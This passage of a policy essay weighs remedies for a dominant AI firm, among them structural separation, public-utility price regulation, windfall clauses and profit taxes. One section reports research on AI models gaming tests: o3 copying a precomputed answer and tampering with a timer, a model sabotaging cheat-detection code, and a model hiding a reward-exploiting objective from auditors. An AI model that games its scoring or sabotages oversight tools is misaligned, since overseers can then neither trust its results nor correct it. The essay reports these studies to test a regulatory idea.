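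Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, has the most sweeping plan. Her National AI Charter Act, outlined on 1 October 2026, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). When an interviewer asked on 1 December whether Amazon's cloud division would have to choose between the two and sell one, Jayapal said it would (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

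| Proposal | What it would separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud from models and applications | Google could keep its chips and cloud together, but not with its Gemini models |
| AI Now Institute, first option | Cloud from general-purpose models | Amazon could not own both its cloud and its Nova models |
| AI Now Institute, second option | Cloud from the rest of a large technology company | Microsoft would have to sell Azure |
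| AI Now Institute, third option | General-purpose models from other AI markets | OpenAI could probably not own both its GPT models and ChatGPT |
| AI Now Institute, fourth option | Chip design from investment in AI developers | Nvidia could not own shares in OpenAI |
| Open Markets Institute | Cloud from the rest of a dominant technology company | Amazon would have to sell its cloud division |
| Jayapal | Chips and cloud from AI systems, and AI companies from search, social media, retail, banking, pharmaceuticals and some other sectors | Google could not own both its cloud and Gemini, and Gemini's owner could not run a search engine |

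The split between infrastructure and systems resembles Glass-Steagall, while the ban on owning retailers or drug companies is closer to the separation of banking from commerce. Jayapal wants that ban so that AI "isn't baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses", as she wrote in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). She would also ban shared directors, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals, which would close most of the loopholes that the railroads used. The drawback is that Amazon and Google could no longer finance Anthropic by buying its shares.

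Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company". Amazon's Bedrock service, which lets cloud customers use other developers' models, could count as infrastructure or as an AI system. It is also unclear whether a developer would have to sell data centres it built only for its own models.

The Federal Communications Commission had similar trouble in 1971, when it told telephone companies to keep data processing in separate subsidiaries. Some new services both carried and processed data, so by 1980 the commission had to draw a new line between basic transmission and everything built on it. Jayapal may also struggle to get votes. A House committee approved her 2021 bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest, but the full House never voted on it.

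### Double markup

The standard economic objection to separation is that two monopolists in a row charge customers more than one would. Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. An integrated monopolist earns (P − 20)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of $60, where it sells 40 units and makes $1,600.

Now split it into a supplier, which makes the product, and a retailer, which has no costs except what it pays the supplier. If the supplier charges w, the retailer's best price is halfway between w and 100:

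P = (100 + w) / 2, so Q = (100 − w) / 2.

The supplier therefore earns (w − 20)(100 − w) / 2, which is highest when w is $60. The retailer adds its own markup and charges $80, which is more than the integrated firm charged, and sales fall to 20 units. The supplier makes $800 and the retailer $400. Their combined profit of $1,200 is $400 less than the integrated firm made.

The harm comes from the retailer's monopoly, so it disappears if many retailers compete, because they then resell at cost. The supplier still charges $60, and customers pay $60 and buy 40 units, as before the split. With only a few retailers, the harm is smaller but remains. In the usual textbook model, in which each retailer decides how much to sell, two retailers would bring the price to about $73 and four to $68.

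Even with only one retailer, the supplier could avoid a double markup by charging $20 a unit plus a fixed annual fee. The retailer would then choose the same $60 price as the integrated firm, and the fee would determine how the two split the $1,600. Companies that negotiate with each other regularly can often agree on such a contract, though a rule requiring the same terms for every buyer might make that harder.

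Double markup is thus a serious objection to splitting off a business that will itself be a monopoly, but a weak one if the new owner will face plenty of competition. But the price in these examples never falls below $60, so separation leaves customers better off only if it brings in better products or, eventually, a second supplier. Khan accepts that prices may rise and would weigh this against the extra innovation she expects from companies that no longer fear their supplier. Nobody can measure that innovation in advance, and the platform itself may invest less.

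### What a vertical split would do to the leading firm

A vertical split separates a supplier from the businesses that use its product. The American government would need new legislation to impose one on the leading firm. Such a law could require the firm to sell its application business and keep only the model.

Separation would change very little at first. The model company could charge competing application companies $8 a task and keep the whole $5 billion profit, and insurers would still pay $9. If the spun-off application business remained the only buyer, markups by both companies could raise the price, but not above the $10 that the old suppliers charge. Insurers would lose at most the $1 billion a year they now save.

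The split would do more good in the long run. A model company with no application of its own has to sell to other companies, so it wants those buyers to be as good as possible. A newcomer with a rival model could also sell it to independent application companies, though this matters only if somebody else can build such a model.

Most of the AI proposals would leave the firm's advantage in place, because they separate cloud computing from model development and the advantage is in the model. The firm would already comply if it rents its computers. If it owns data centres, it would have to sell them and rent computing power like everyone else, which might raise its costs a little but would not help its competitors match its model.

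Separation is more useful for keeping the firm out of its customers' business. Suppose it bought an insurer that handled 10 million claims a year. Checking each claim would cost $4, while competing insurers paid $9, so its insurer would have a $50 million annual advantage over a rival of the same size. The firm could also study its rivals' claims. A ban on owning insurers would prevent this without reducing the $5 billion the firm already earns, so it would do little to discourage the original research. Policyholders might lose out, though, since an insurer with such low checking costs could offer cheaper policies.

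### Splitting the firm into competitors

A horizontal split divides one business into several that compete with each other. The 1911 break-up of Standard Oil was mostly horizontal, while the 1984 break-up of AT&T was mostly vertical. Only a horizontal split of the leading firm would create a second company with equally good AI, and so put pressure on the $9 price.

An AI developer is in one respect unusually easy to divide, because a court can give both halves a complete copy of the model's weights, whereas it would have to choose which half of a manufacturer gets each factory. The court can also have user data and software copied, although two companies would then have to guard them. It can divide the chips that serve customers along with the customers.

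The chips used for training are harder to divide. If a training run takes three months on 100,000 chips, it takes at least six months on 50,000. Each successor would have to accept slower progress, train a smaller model or rent more chips, and both would spend much of their money discovering the same things. This duplication is why the break-up in the earlier example raised the cost of a task from $4 to $6.

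For a while the price could fall well below $6. The existing model is already paid for, and in that example running it costs only $2 a task, so two companies with identical models might undercut each other almost to that level. Insurers would benefit, but neither company would earn enough to train the next model. The companies might realise this and avoid competing hard on price, in which case the split would achieve much less.

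Staff are the hardest to divide, because a court cannot copy a researcher or order one to work for a particular company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. If most of the leading firm's best researchers chose the same successor, that company could be well ahead again after a generation or two of models.

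This problem shrinks if AI takes over more of the research. Each copy of the weights would then contain some of the researchers' skill, and how fast each successor company improved would depend more on how many chips it had, which a court can count.

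## The case for regulating the firm as a public utility

A vertical split would leave the leading firm's $9 price roughly unchanged, and a horizontal split would make insurers pay for two research programmes. Public utility regulation would keep the firm intact and let it remain a monopoly, but require it to serve every customer on fair terms at prices that a public commission approves.

The idea has some support inside the industry, at least as a figure of speech, though lawyers use the word "utility" more strictly. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as foreseeing a future where intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water".

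### From grain elevators to airlines

In the early 1870s, nine firms ran the 14 large warehouses in Chicago that stored grain on its way from western farms to eastern cities, and they agreed each year on what to charge. Illinois passed a law setting a maximum price, and two warehouse owners challenged it. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, holding that the public may control a private business that is "affected with a public interest". In 1934 the Court added that there is no closed list of such businesses. An American legislature could therefore set the leading firm's price without first proving that the firm resembles a warehouse or a railroad.

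The railroads' worst abuse was favouritism. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* describes how Standard Oil secretly received preferential rates. In one case from 1885, an Ohio railroad charged Standard Oil 10 cents a barrel and an independent oil producer 35 cents, and agreed to give Standard 25 of the producer's 35 cents. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned secret discounts, required railroads to publish their rates, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules. The commission could not set rates until Congress gave it that power in 1906.

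Wisconsin and New York put electricity and gas companies under state commissions in 1907, and most other states followed. Some of the companies had asked for regulation. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, called for it in 1898, partly because he preferred it to competition or a takeover by the city. Under this arrangement, a company gets a monopoly in its territory, and in return it serves everyone there and accepts prices based on cost. Such private monopolies still deliver about 70 percent of America's electricity and 95 percent of its natural gas, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026).

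Regulation also spread to industries that could have been competitive. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines, and approved none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged about half as much on similar routes. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and most trucking and rail rates in 1980.

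The airlines' history is a good reason to separate price control from the exclusive territory that usually came with it. A commission could cap the leading firm's price and still let anyone compete with that firm.

### Serving everyone on the same terms

Before regulatory commissions existed, English courts required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers to accept any customer who could pay, a principle now called common carriage. An electricity company must likewise connect any house in its territory. Under a similar duty to serve, the leading AI firm would have to sell to small insurers as well as large ones, and it could not cut off an application company for agreeing to be bought by a competitor, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. It could still refuse customers who misused the model if it applied the same rule to everybody.

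Non-discrimination means charging similar customers similar prices. A large insurer could pay less if it cost less to serve, but the firm could not offer 50 cents off to insurers that promised to buy from nobody else. Published prices, which regulators call tariffs, make such deals easier to spot. They also make it easier for competitors to match one another's prices, which is partly why the Federal Communications Commission in 1996 ordered long-distance telephone companies to stop filing tariffs. Price matching is a small problem when one firm has 90 percent of a market, but a bigger one when several firms lead it.

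Neither duty would do anything about the monopoly profit, since the firm could serve every insurer in the country at exactly $9.

### How a commission sets the price

The traditional method is to work out how much revenue the company needs:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed return × capital invested).

Suppose the leading firm spends $3 billion a year on operations, including electricity, salaries and depreciation of its equipment and models, and its investors have $10 billion in the business. If the regulator allowed a 10 percent return, the firm's revenue would be $3 billion plus $1 billion, or $4 billion. It sells a billion tasks, so the price would be $4 instead of $9. Insurers would save another $5 billion a year, and the firm would still earn $1 billion.

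No other tool discussed so far gets the price this low without duplicating the research. But the result depends on two numbers that are hard to settle for an AI company.

A regulator would have to decide what return to allow the firm's investors. In *Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court said that investors should earn about as much as they would from other businesses with similar risks. American electricity companies are typically allowed a little under 10 percent on their shareholders' money, because customers pay for nearly everything the companies sensibly build. The leading firm's investors took a much bigger risk. If the price also had to cover the nine failed companies' losses, at about $2.90 a task, the allowed return would be 39 percent and the price $6.90. A commission that looked only at the firm's risks after it had won would allow far less, which could discourage the next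 ten companies from taking the same risk.

The commission must also estimate how long a model will last. If a training run costs $2 billion and the commission spreads the cost over ten years, customers pay $200 million a year. If it assumes the model will be obsolete in two years, they pay $1 billion a year, or 80 cents more on each task. A model's useful life is harder to predict than that of a power line, which an electricity commission can be fairly confident will still be useful in 2050.

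### Padded capital and weak incentives

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out a flaw in the formula. If a company can raise money at a cost of r and earn a return of s, and s is higher, it gains (s − r) on every extra dollar it invests, whether or not customers need the investment. In their model, the company keeps adding capital until the last dollar brings in yearly revenue of only

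r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the profit the company would gain if the regulator loosened the limit by a dollar. An unregulated company would stop at r.

Suppose the leading firm's investors need a 10 percent return, but the commission allows 12 percent to be safe. The firm needs more computing power. It can rent it for $450 million a year, or spend $3 billion on a data centre that costs $200 million a year to run. Including the investors' 10 percent, the data centre costs $500 million a year, so renting is cheaper. But rent is an operating cost, on which the firm earns nothing, while the data centre earns its owners $60 million a year more than they need, so the firm builds it. Customers then pay $560 million a year instead of $450 million, or 11 cents more per task.

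Studies of American power companies in the 1970s disagreed about how much of this padding there was, but the complaint is still common. Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026) argues that today's rules reward inefficient building and reports that utilities asked for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025. That total is weak evidence of padding, because the group campaigns for public ownership and some of the increases pay for power that new data centres need.

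Utility commissions can refuse to let a company charge customers for wasteful projects, as they did in the 1980s when nuclear plants ran billions of dollars over budget. This would be harder with AI research. A $3 billion training run that barely improves the model may have been a reasonable bet, and the people best able to judge that are employed by the firm or its competitors.

The formula also gives the firm little reason to cut costs. If it reduced its operating costs from $3 billion to $2.5 billion, the commission would lower the price to $3.50, and its profit would stay at $1 billion. In practice, though, the firm keeps the savings until the commission next reviews its prices, which may not be for a few years.

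Price caps turn that delay into a policy. Stephen Littlechild, a British economist, proposed them in 1983 for British Telecom, which the government was about to privatise. The regulator sets a path for prices several years ahead:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X).

A price cap of this kind limits yearly price changes to inflation minus X, where X is the yearly improvement in efficiency that the regulator expects. British Telecom's X was initially 3 percent, fixed for five years. If the leading firm charged $4 a task, with inflation at 3 percent and X at 8 percent, its price would have to fall to $3.80 after a year. If it cut its costs to $3.50, it would keep 30 cents a task. It would also no longer profit from padding its capital, at least until the regulator used that capital to recalculate the cap.

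A company under a price cap can also save money by giving worse service, and complaints about British Telecom's repairs and broken payphones rose sharply in 1987. Choosing X is a harder problem. As Britain's electricity regulator, Littlechild set new caps for the regional electricity companies in 1994. Within months one company, trying to fight off a takeover, promised its shareholders so much money that the caps looked far too generous, and he reopened them in 1995.

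AI costs are much less predictable than the cost of running power lines. If the leading firm's costs halved to $2 in the first year, it would earn an extra $1.80 on every task at the capped price of $3.80. The regulator could let it keep the money or tighten the cap early. Firms that expect the regulator to tighten the cap have less reason to cut costs.

### Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal

Narechania and Sitaraman want to apply this body of law to AI, mainly through rules on access and only in small part through price control. Chip companies would have to treat customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud companies would have to serve every customer at public, uniform prices, and similar rules could cover models and the data that companies sell for training. The plan would also make it easier to switch cloud providers, much as telephone companies have to let customers keep their numbers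 when they switch.

Supporters of utility regulation prefer rules made in advance because an antitrust case deals with one company at a time and may take years, and the market may be beyond repair by the time it ends. An agency can write one rule for the whole industry, consult the public and change the rule later. It can also hire specialists, whereas judges usually know little about new technology.

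Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. They argue that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not. A few companies control the chips and cloud computing that everyone else depends on. Waiting also makes regulation harder, a problem David Collingridge described in 1980 that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the industry has become powerful enough to stop them. The argument about structure is more convincing for chips and cloud computing than for models, where low-cost followers have appeared since Narechania and Sitaraman wrote in 2024.

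Proponents also expect rules against discrimination to increase innovation among companies that build on AI. Their main example is the internet, where regulators stopped network operators from discriminating against the services that used their lines, and those services grew enormously. Without such rules, investors may avoid start-ups that a dominant platform could drive out of business.

Someone would have to enforce these rules. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare the government's current practice of stretching laws written for other industries to the hasty patches programmers pile up when short of time.

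### Which part of the firm to regulate

There has never been a fixed test for what counts as a utility, but according to Sitaraman, utilities usually provide a service that many other activities depend on, in a market where competition works badly. By that standard, the leading firm's insurance checks are a doubtful case because only insurers use them. The AI model behind the checks is a better candidate if companies in many industries could build on it.

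McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, also thinks regulators should look at particular assets and services instead of whole companies. He proposes five conditions for treating something as a natural monopoly:

- its economies of scale or network effects never run out;
- competing versions of the product differ little;
- it can be separated from the company's competitive businesses;
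- it has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough; and
- regulating it would serve an important social purpose.

The leading firm's model would do well on the second and third conditions, because an insurer mostly cares whether a check is correct and what it costs, and the firm could put the model in a separate company. Whether it meets the first depends on whether AI is a natural monopoly, and it could meet the fourth only after some years. General chatbots would probably fail the second. Goldstein and Salib note that some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that customers may keep paying for several assistants even if one is better on average.

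### Regulating quality without a forecast

Price control has to come with some control of quality, because a company that cannot raise its price may sell something worse for the same money. Goldstein and Salib think controlling quality would be "a disaster for AI". The government would have to set the quality standards itself or invite companies to bid for the right to supply a product it specified. Either way, officials would be deciding what better AI means. Goldstein and Salib doubt that officials would be good at this, mainly because they think nobody is.

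Recent history supports the concern that utility regulation could tie a firm to outdated investment plans. Until late 2024, developers improved their best models mostly by training them on more human writing. Then came reasoning models, which improve by attempting hard problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. A commission approving five-year investment plans in 2023 would probably have committed the firm to a lot of spending on text before this newer method arrived.

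The objection is strongest against a commission that picks one supplier and approves its research. It is much weaker against the access rules that Narechania and Sitaraman emphasise, because a cloud company can treat its customers equally without anyone forecasting what they will build. It is also weaker for a narrow product such as insurance checks, where a regulator can count how many are wrong.

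A regulator could control the price of an existing product without specifying the next one, as happened in British broadband. In 2018 the regulator, Ofcom, capped the wholesale price of one fairly basic speed on BT's network and left the faster services uncapped. A regulator could similarly require the leading firm to keep selling today's check for $4, while letting it charge whatever it liked for a better one. Insurers would pay more only if the improvement was worth it to them, and the firm would still have a reason to make it. The regulator would have to update the capped version from time to time so that it stayed good enough to use.

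### Costs that many products share

Crane has a different objection. The firms he expects AI to produce will share costs across many products, some in regulated markets and some not. A commission that wants to base one product's price on its cost must first decide how much of the shared cost to assign to that product.

Suppose the leading firm's model also writes software and answers legal questions, and training it costs $2 billion a year. Insurance checks are 80 percent of the tasks but bring in 40 percent of the revenue. The commission would assign $1.60 of the training cost to each check if it divided the cost by number of tasks, but 80 cents if it divided the cost by revenue. Neither method is wrong, and the firm will argue for whichever puts more of the cost on the regulated product, so that it can charge less where it faces competition.

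American telephone regulators faced this problem for decades, and used formulas to divide the cost of each local line between local and long-distance calls. The formulas distorted prices, and economists complained that they were arbitrary, but the system worked well enough to keep the lines running. A price cap can also cover the average price of a group of products, as British Telecom's did, which avoids dividing the costs among them. Crane's objection is therefore serious for prices based on each product's cost, but less serious for price caps.

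### Crane's alternative

Crane would keep the old duty to serve customers without discrimination, but the regulator would control what the firm's AI is told to maximise instead of setting prices. A monopolist would normally tell its AI to maximise profit. The regulator would require the firm to tell it to maximise the total benefit to everyone involved, and to divide that benefit among owners, customers and workers by a fixed formula.

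The leading firm's AI saves $6 a task, of which insurers now get $1 and the firm gets $5. Suppose the formula gave half of the saving to customers, a third to the owners and a sixth to the firm's workers. The price would fall to $7, the owners would keep $2 and the workers would get $1. If the cost of a task then fell from $4 to $3, the saving would grow to $7 and the owners' share to about $2.33. The owners would gain from every improvement, which Crane considers an important advantage over traditional regulation. An owners' share of $2 a task is also just enough to justify the ten companies' original bets if the winner expected to keep its lead.

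Regulators can make a firm share the benefit of its AI without controlling the AI's objective. In the 1870s, Parliament let some London gas companies raise their dividends by a quarter of a percentage point for every penny they took off the price of gas. From 1889 one of them, South Metropolitan, also paid its workers a bonus that grew as the price fell, partly to weaken their union.

The size of the benefit is hard to measure. Today the old suppliers' $10 price provides a comparison. Once they have closed, someone will have to estimate what insurers would otherwise have paid, and the firm will want that estimate to be high.

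Crane considers instead making parts of the firm compete with each other by giving the AI in each part its own objective. He rejects this because the systems might learn to collude, and because separate profit-maximisers could create a double markup. He accepts that overseeing an AI's objective would be extremely complex. But he thinks the AI would have to work out how to meet the objective, and regulators would have capable AI of their own to help them check it.

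### Can a regulator read an AI's aims?

The plan depends on Crane's premise that an AI's objective reveals its aims, but one of his own examples counts against it. He cites research on pricing algorithms that all had the objective of maximising profit. Those that learned only from the results of their own actions tended towards monopoly prices, while those that also learned from what other actions would have earned tended towards competitive prices. An inspector who read only the objective could not have told the two kinds apart.

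Language models are harder still, because training shapes them in ways that their developers do not write down. In June 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported that it had asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. It was pursuing a high score, as its training had encouraged, rather than the faster program METR wanted. An AI told to maximise the benefit to customers could similarly learn to raise whatever number the regulator used to measure that benefit.

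Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a direct test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on exercises where cheating earned a reward. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. In another version, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The reward was the same and the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by at least three-quarters.

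The experiment shows that two models can receive the same rewards for the same behaviour and develop different aims, so a regulator cannot learn everything it needs from the training objective. It does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers had set the model up to cheat.

The developers have not solved this problem either. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call making models follow their intended instructions an unsolved technical problem. They describe experiments in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They blame badly designed tests as well as the models, so the attacks don't clearly show what the models were aiming to do. But a regulator who had read the training objectives beforehand probably would not have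 predicted the attacks.

Examining the trained model itself is more promising. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A regulator would therefore need much more than a copy of the objective, and would have to repeat the work for each important new model. Its task might also be harder, because the teams knew there was something to find.

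Crane's plan would also let regulators monitor what a system does after they have approved its objective, and that part still works. Monitoring may be all they need for the leading firm. A commission can find the $9 price on an invoice and cap it without knowing the model's objective. If the firm instead let its AI quote each insurer a different price, the commission could submit sample claims from insurers of different sizes and compare the quotes.

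## The case for sharing the firm's profits or computing power

A price cap takes away the leading firm's monopoly profit by lowering the price insurers pay. A government could instead leave the price at $9 and collect part of the $5 billion afterwards, or make the firm give other people some of its computing power. Supporters don't want to break up the firm, because they value what its AI can do and object mainly to how few people gain from it.

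Taking some of the firm's profit moves money from its owners to other people but does not reduce its market power. Sharing computing power can reduce that market power, but only if a shortage of chips has been holding competitors back.

### The Windfall Clause

A windfall obligation is a promise or legal duty to hand over part of an extraordinarily large profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known version, in which AI companies voluntarily sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to the world economy. The companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would succeed. The other party would be a "distributor", an organisation that spends the money for the public's benefit.

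The payment depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output, and the rates work like income tax brackets. The table applies the proposal's illustrative rates to a company whose profit is 2 percent of world output, assuming output of $120 trillion, roughly today's figure.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket | Owed by a company earning $2.4 trillion |
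|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | Nothing |

The company would owe about $251 billion, or a little over 10 percent of its profit. Dividing that sum equally would give everyone on Earth about $30.

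The leading firm would owe nothing under the clause. Its $5 billion profit is about 0.004 percent of world output, so it would have to earn 24 times as much before it owed anything, and 240 times as much before it reached the 20 percent rate. When O’Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company above the first bracket. Apple, with a pre-tax profit of about $133 billion in its 2025 financial year, would now be just above it and owe less than $200 million. The clause is meant for an AI company far larger than any that has existed, and it does nothing about an ordinary monopoly.

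### Why a company might sign, and whether it would pay

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs to gain goodwill, hire researchers more easily, and face less risk of heavy taxes or expropriation. They suggest that people who expect to benefit from the payments might press governments to leave the company alone. Such pressure would help the company, but it is a drawback for anyone who thinks a court may one day have to break it up.

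The oddest precedent cited is Union Minière, a mining company that made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

Company directors must act in the interests of the company, so they need a legal reason to promise away its profits. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors' judgement but require charitable gifts to be reasonable. As a rough guide, judges look at the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, which was 10 percent of taxable income when the proposal appeared. A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. According to the proposal, a court should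 judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. For example, nobody thinks Facebook's directors acted unreasonably by giving Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the whole company was worth about $100 million, even though he later made more than $5 billion from them.

The expected cost of signing early is small. In the proposal's example, a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would then owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments have an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

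But the legal argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If the same company had a 50 percent chance of reaching that profit within five years, the promise would cost it about $1.4 trillion. Directors would struggle to show that goodwill was worth that much, and few would want to try. The clause therefore has to bind companies long before it looks necessary.

A company that had signed would also have strong reasons to escape the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues address the obvious methods. The contract can cover subsidiaries, so moving profit between them wouldn't avoid the payment. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't either, because the sale price counts as profit. A harder case is a company that never reports much profit because it spends its revenue on chips and research, as AI developers do today. Its owners could become extremely rich from the rising share price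 while the company owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using the company's market value as the trigger instead, but then the company might owe money in a year when it made a loss.

The distributor might also agree to change the contract. OpenAI's early structure resembled a windfall clause, since its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation that replaced this cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of them. The nonprofit may do well from the exchange, but the cap had lasted only about six years, and OpenAI removed it before any investor had reached it.

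### Excess-profits taxes

A legislature can make payment compulsory and choose a much lower threshold. Many governments did this during the two world wars to stop arms makers and other suppliers from getting rich while soldiers died. They taxed profit above a "normal" level, which they had to define.

One way to define a company's normal profit is by its past earnings. Britain's excess profits duty of 1915 taxed whatever a business earned above its pre-war profit, at a rate that reached 80 percent in 1917. The other way is to set a normal return on the company's capital. An American law of 1917 set it between 7 and 9 percent of invested capital, depending on the company's pre-war earnings. In 1940 Congress let companies choose as their normal profit either 95 percent of their average profit in 1936–39 or a return of up to 8 percent on their capital. The top tax rate rose from 50 percent that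 year to 95 percent in 1944.

A tax that compares a firm's profits with its own past profits works badly against a monopoly. In its first year the leading firm would have no past profits, so the tax would treat the whole $5 billion as excess. If the firm had already earned $5 billion a year for four years, the tax would treat another $5 billion as normal. A young competitor whose profits were growing quickly would then pay more than the monopolist. A levy the EU introduced in 2022 has the same problem. It took at least 33 percent of the portion of fossil fuel companies' profits that was more than 20 percent above their recent average. That made sense for a sudden jump in energy prices, but it would miss a firm that had been overcharging for years.

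The capital method suits the leading firm better. If it has $10 billion invested and 8 percent is a normal return, $800 million of its profit is normal and $4.2 billion is excess. A 90 percent tax on the excess would raise $3.78 billion a year and leave the owners $1.22 billion. Even if the lead lasted forever, that income would be worth about $12 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent, less than the $20 billion that the ten original companies needed to justify their bets. Wartime governments could worry less about this, because the war had created much of the profit and nobody had invested years earlier in the hope of it.

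High rates also encourage waste. When the government takes 90 cents of every extra dollar of profit, a lavish office costs the owners only 10 cents on the dollar. The firm's capital is also hard to measure, because accountants usually write off research spending as it happens. If only $2 billion of the leading firm's capital appeared in its accounts, its normal profit would fall to $160 million.

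### A tax on monopoly profit

In theory, a government can take part of a monopoly profit without changing the price at all. If the tax rate is t, the firm keeps

(1 − t) × (P − c) × Q,

where P is the price, c is the cost of a unit and Q is the number it sells at that price. The tax shrinks the profit at every price by the same proportion, so the price that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

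Suppose the leading firm could cut its price to $8 and win the entire market of 1.11 billion tasks, or raise it to $9.50 and keep 800 million. Either way it would earn about $4.4 billion, less than the $5 billion it makes at $9. With a 40 percent tax on profits, it would keep about $2.7 billion at $8, $3 billion at $9 and $2.6 billion at $9.50, so it would still charge $9. The government would get $2 billion, and insurers would pay the same price as before.

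Unlike a tax on profit, a tax on each unit sold raises the cost of supplying one more. The monopolist in the double-markup example, with a cost of $20 and demand of 100 − P, charges $60 and sells 40 units. A 50 percent tax on profit changes neither the price nor the quantity. A tax of $20 a unit raises the monopolist's most profitable price to $70 and cuts sales to 30. The leading firm can pass on less of such a tax, because insurers can go back to the old suppliers at $10.

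The theory requires a tax on pure profit, which is what remains after all costs, including those of failed attempts. If investors expect a 10 percent chance each year that something better will displace the winner, the prize is worth $25 billion. Each of the ten companies then spends $2 billion for a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth $2.5 billion. A 50 percent tax on the winner cuts the value of that chance to $1.25 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it costs, so nobody invests.

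The economist E. Cary Brown pointed out a solution in 1948. If the government also refunds half of what every company spends, each one risks $1 billion for a chance worth $1.25 billion, which is still a good bet. But the government then pays the ten companies $10 billion and collects $12.5 billion in tax from the winner, so it keeps only $2.5 billion. A monopoly tax that leaves the incentive to innovate intact therefore raises much less than one would expect from its rate.

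Slawson proposes a "monopoly tax", the only tax discussed here that is meant to reduce market power. The rate would rise with a firm's market share. Slawson hopes the tax would push up the monopolist's price and so make room for newcomers, and the government could lend the revenue to start-ups at low interest. A tax on pure profit would leave the price unchanged, so Slawson's tax would have to fall on sales, and customers would pay more until newcomers arrived. The loans are probably the more useful half of the proposal, since they help newcomers without making insurance checks more expensive.

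### Recent tax proposals

Most recent American proposals aim to pay for the effects of AI on workers, not to weaken a dominant firm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that the government might take 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn each time somebody uses a model. At that rate, the leading firm would pay $270 million a year. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that taxes on relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax, could finance a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

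Members of Congress have proposed several taxes of this kind. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry and lists ideas including an excise tax on data centres' energy. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly. Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

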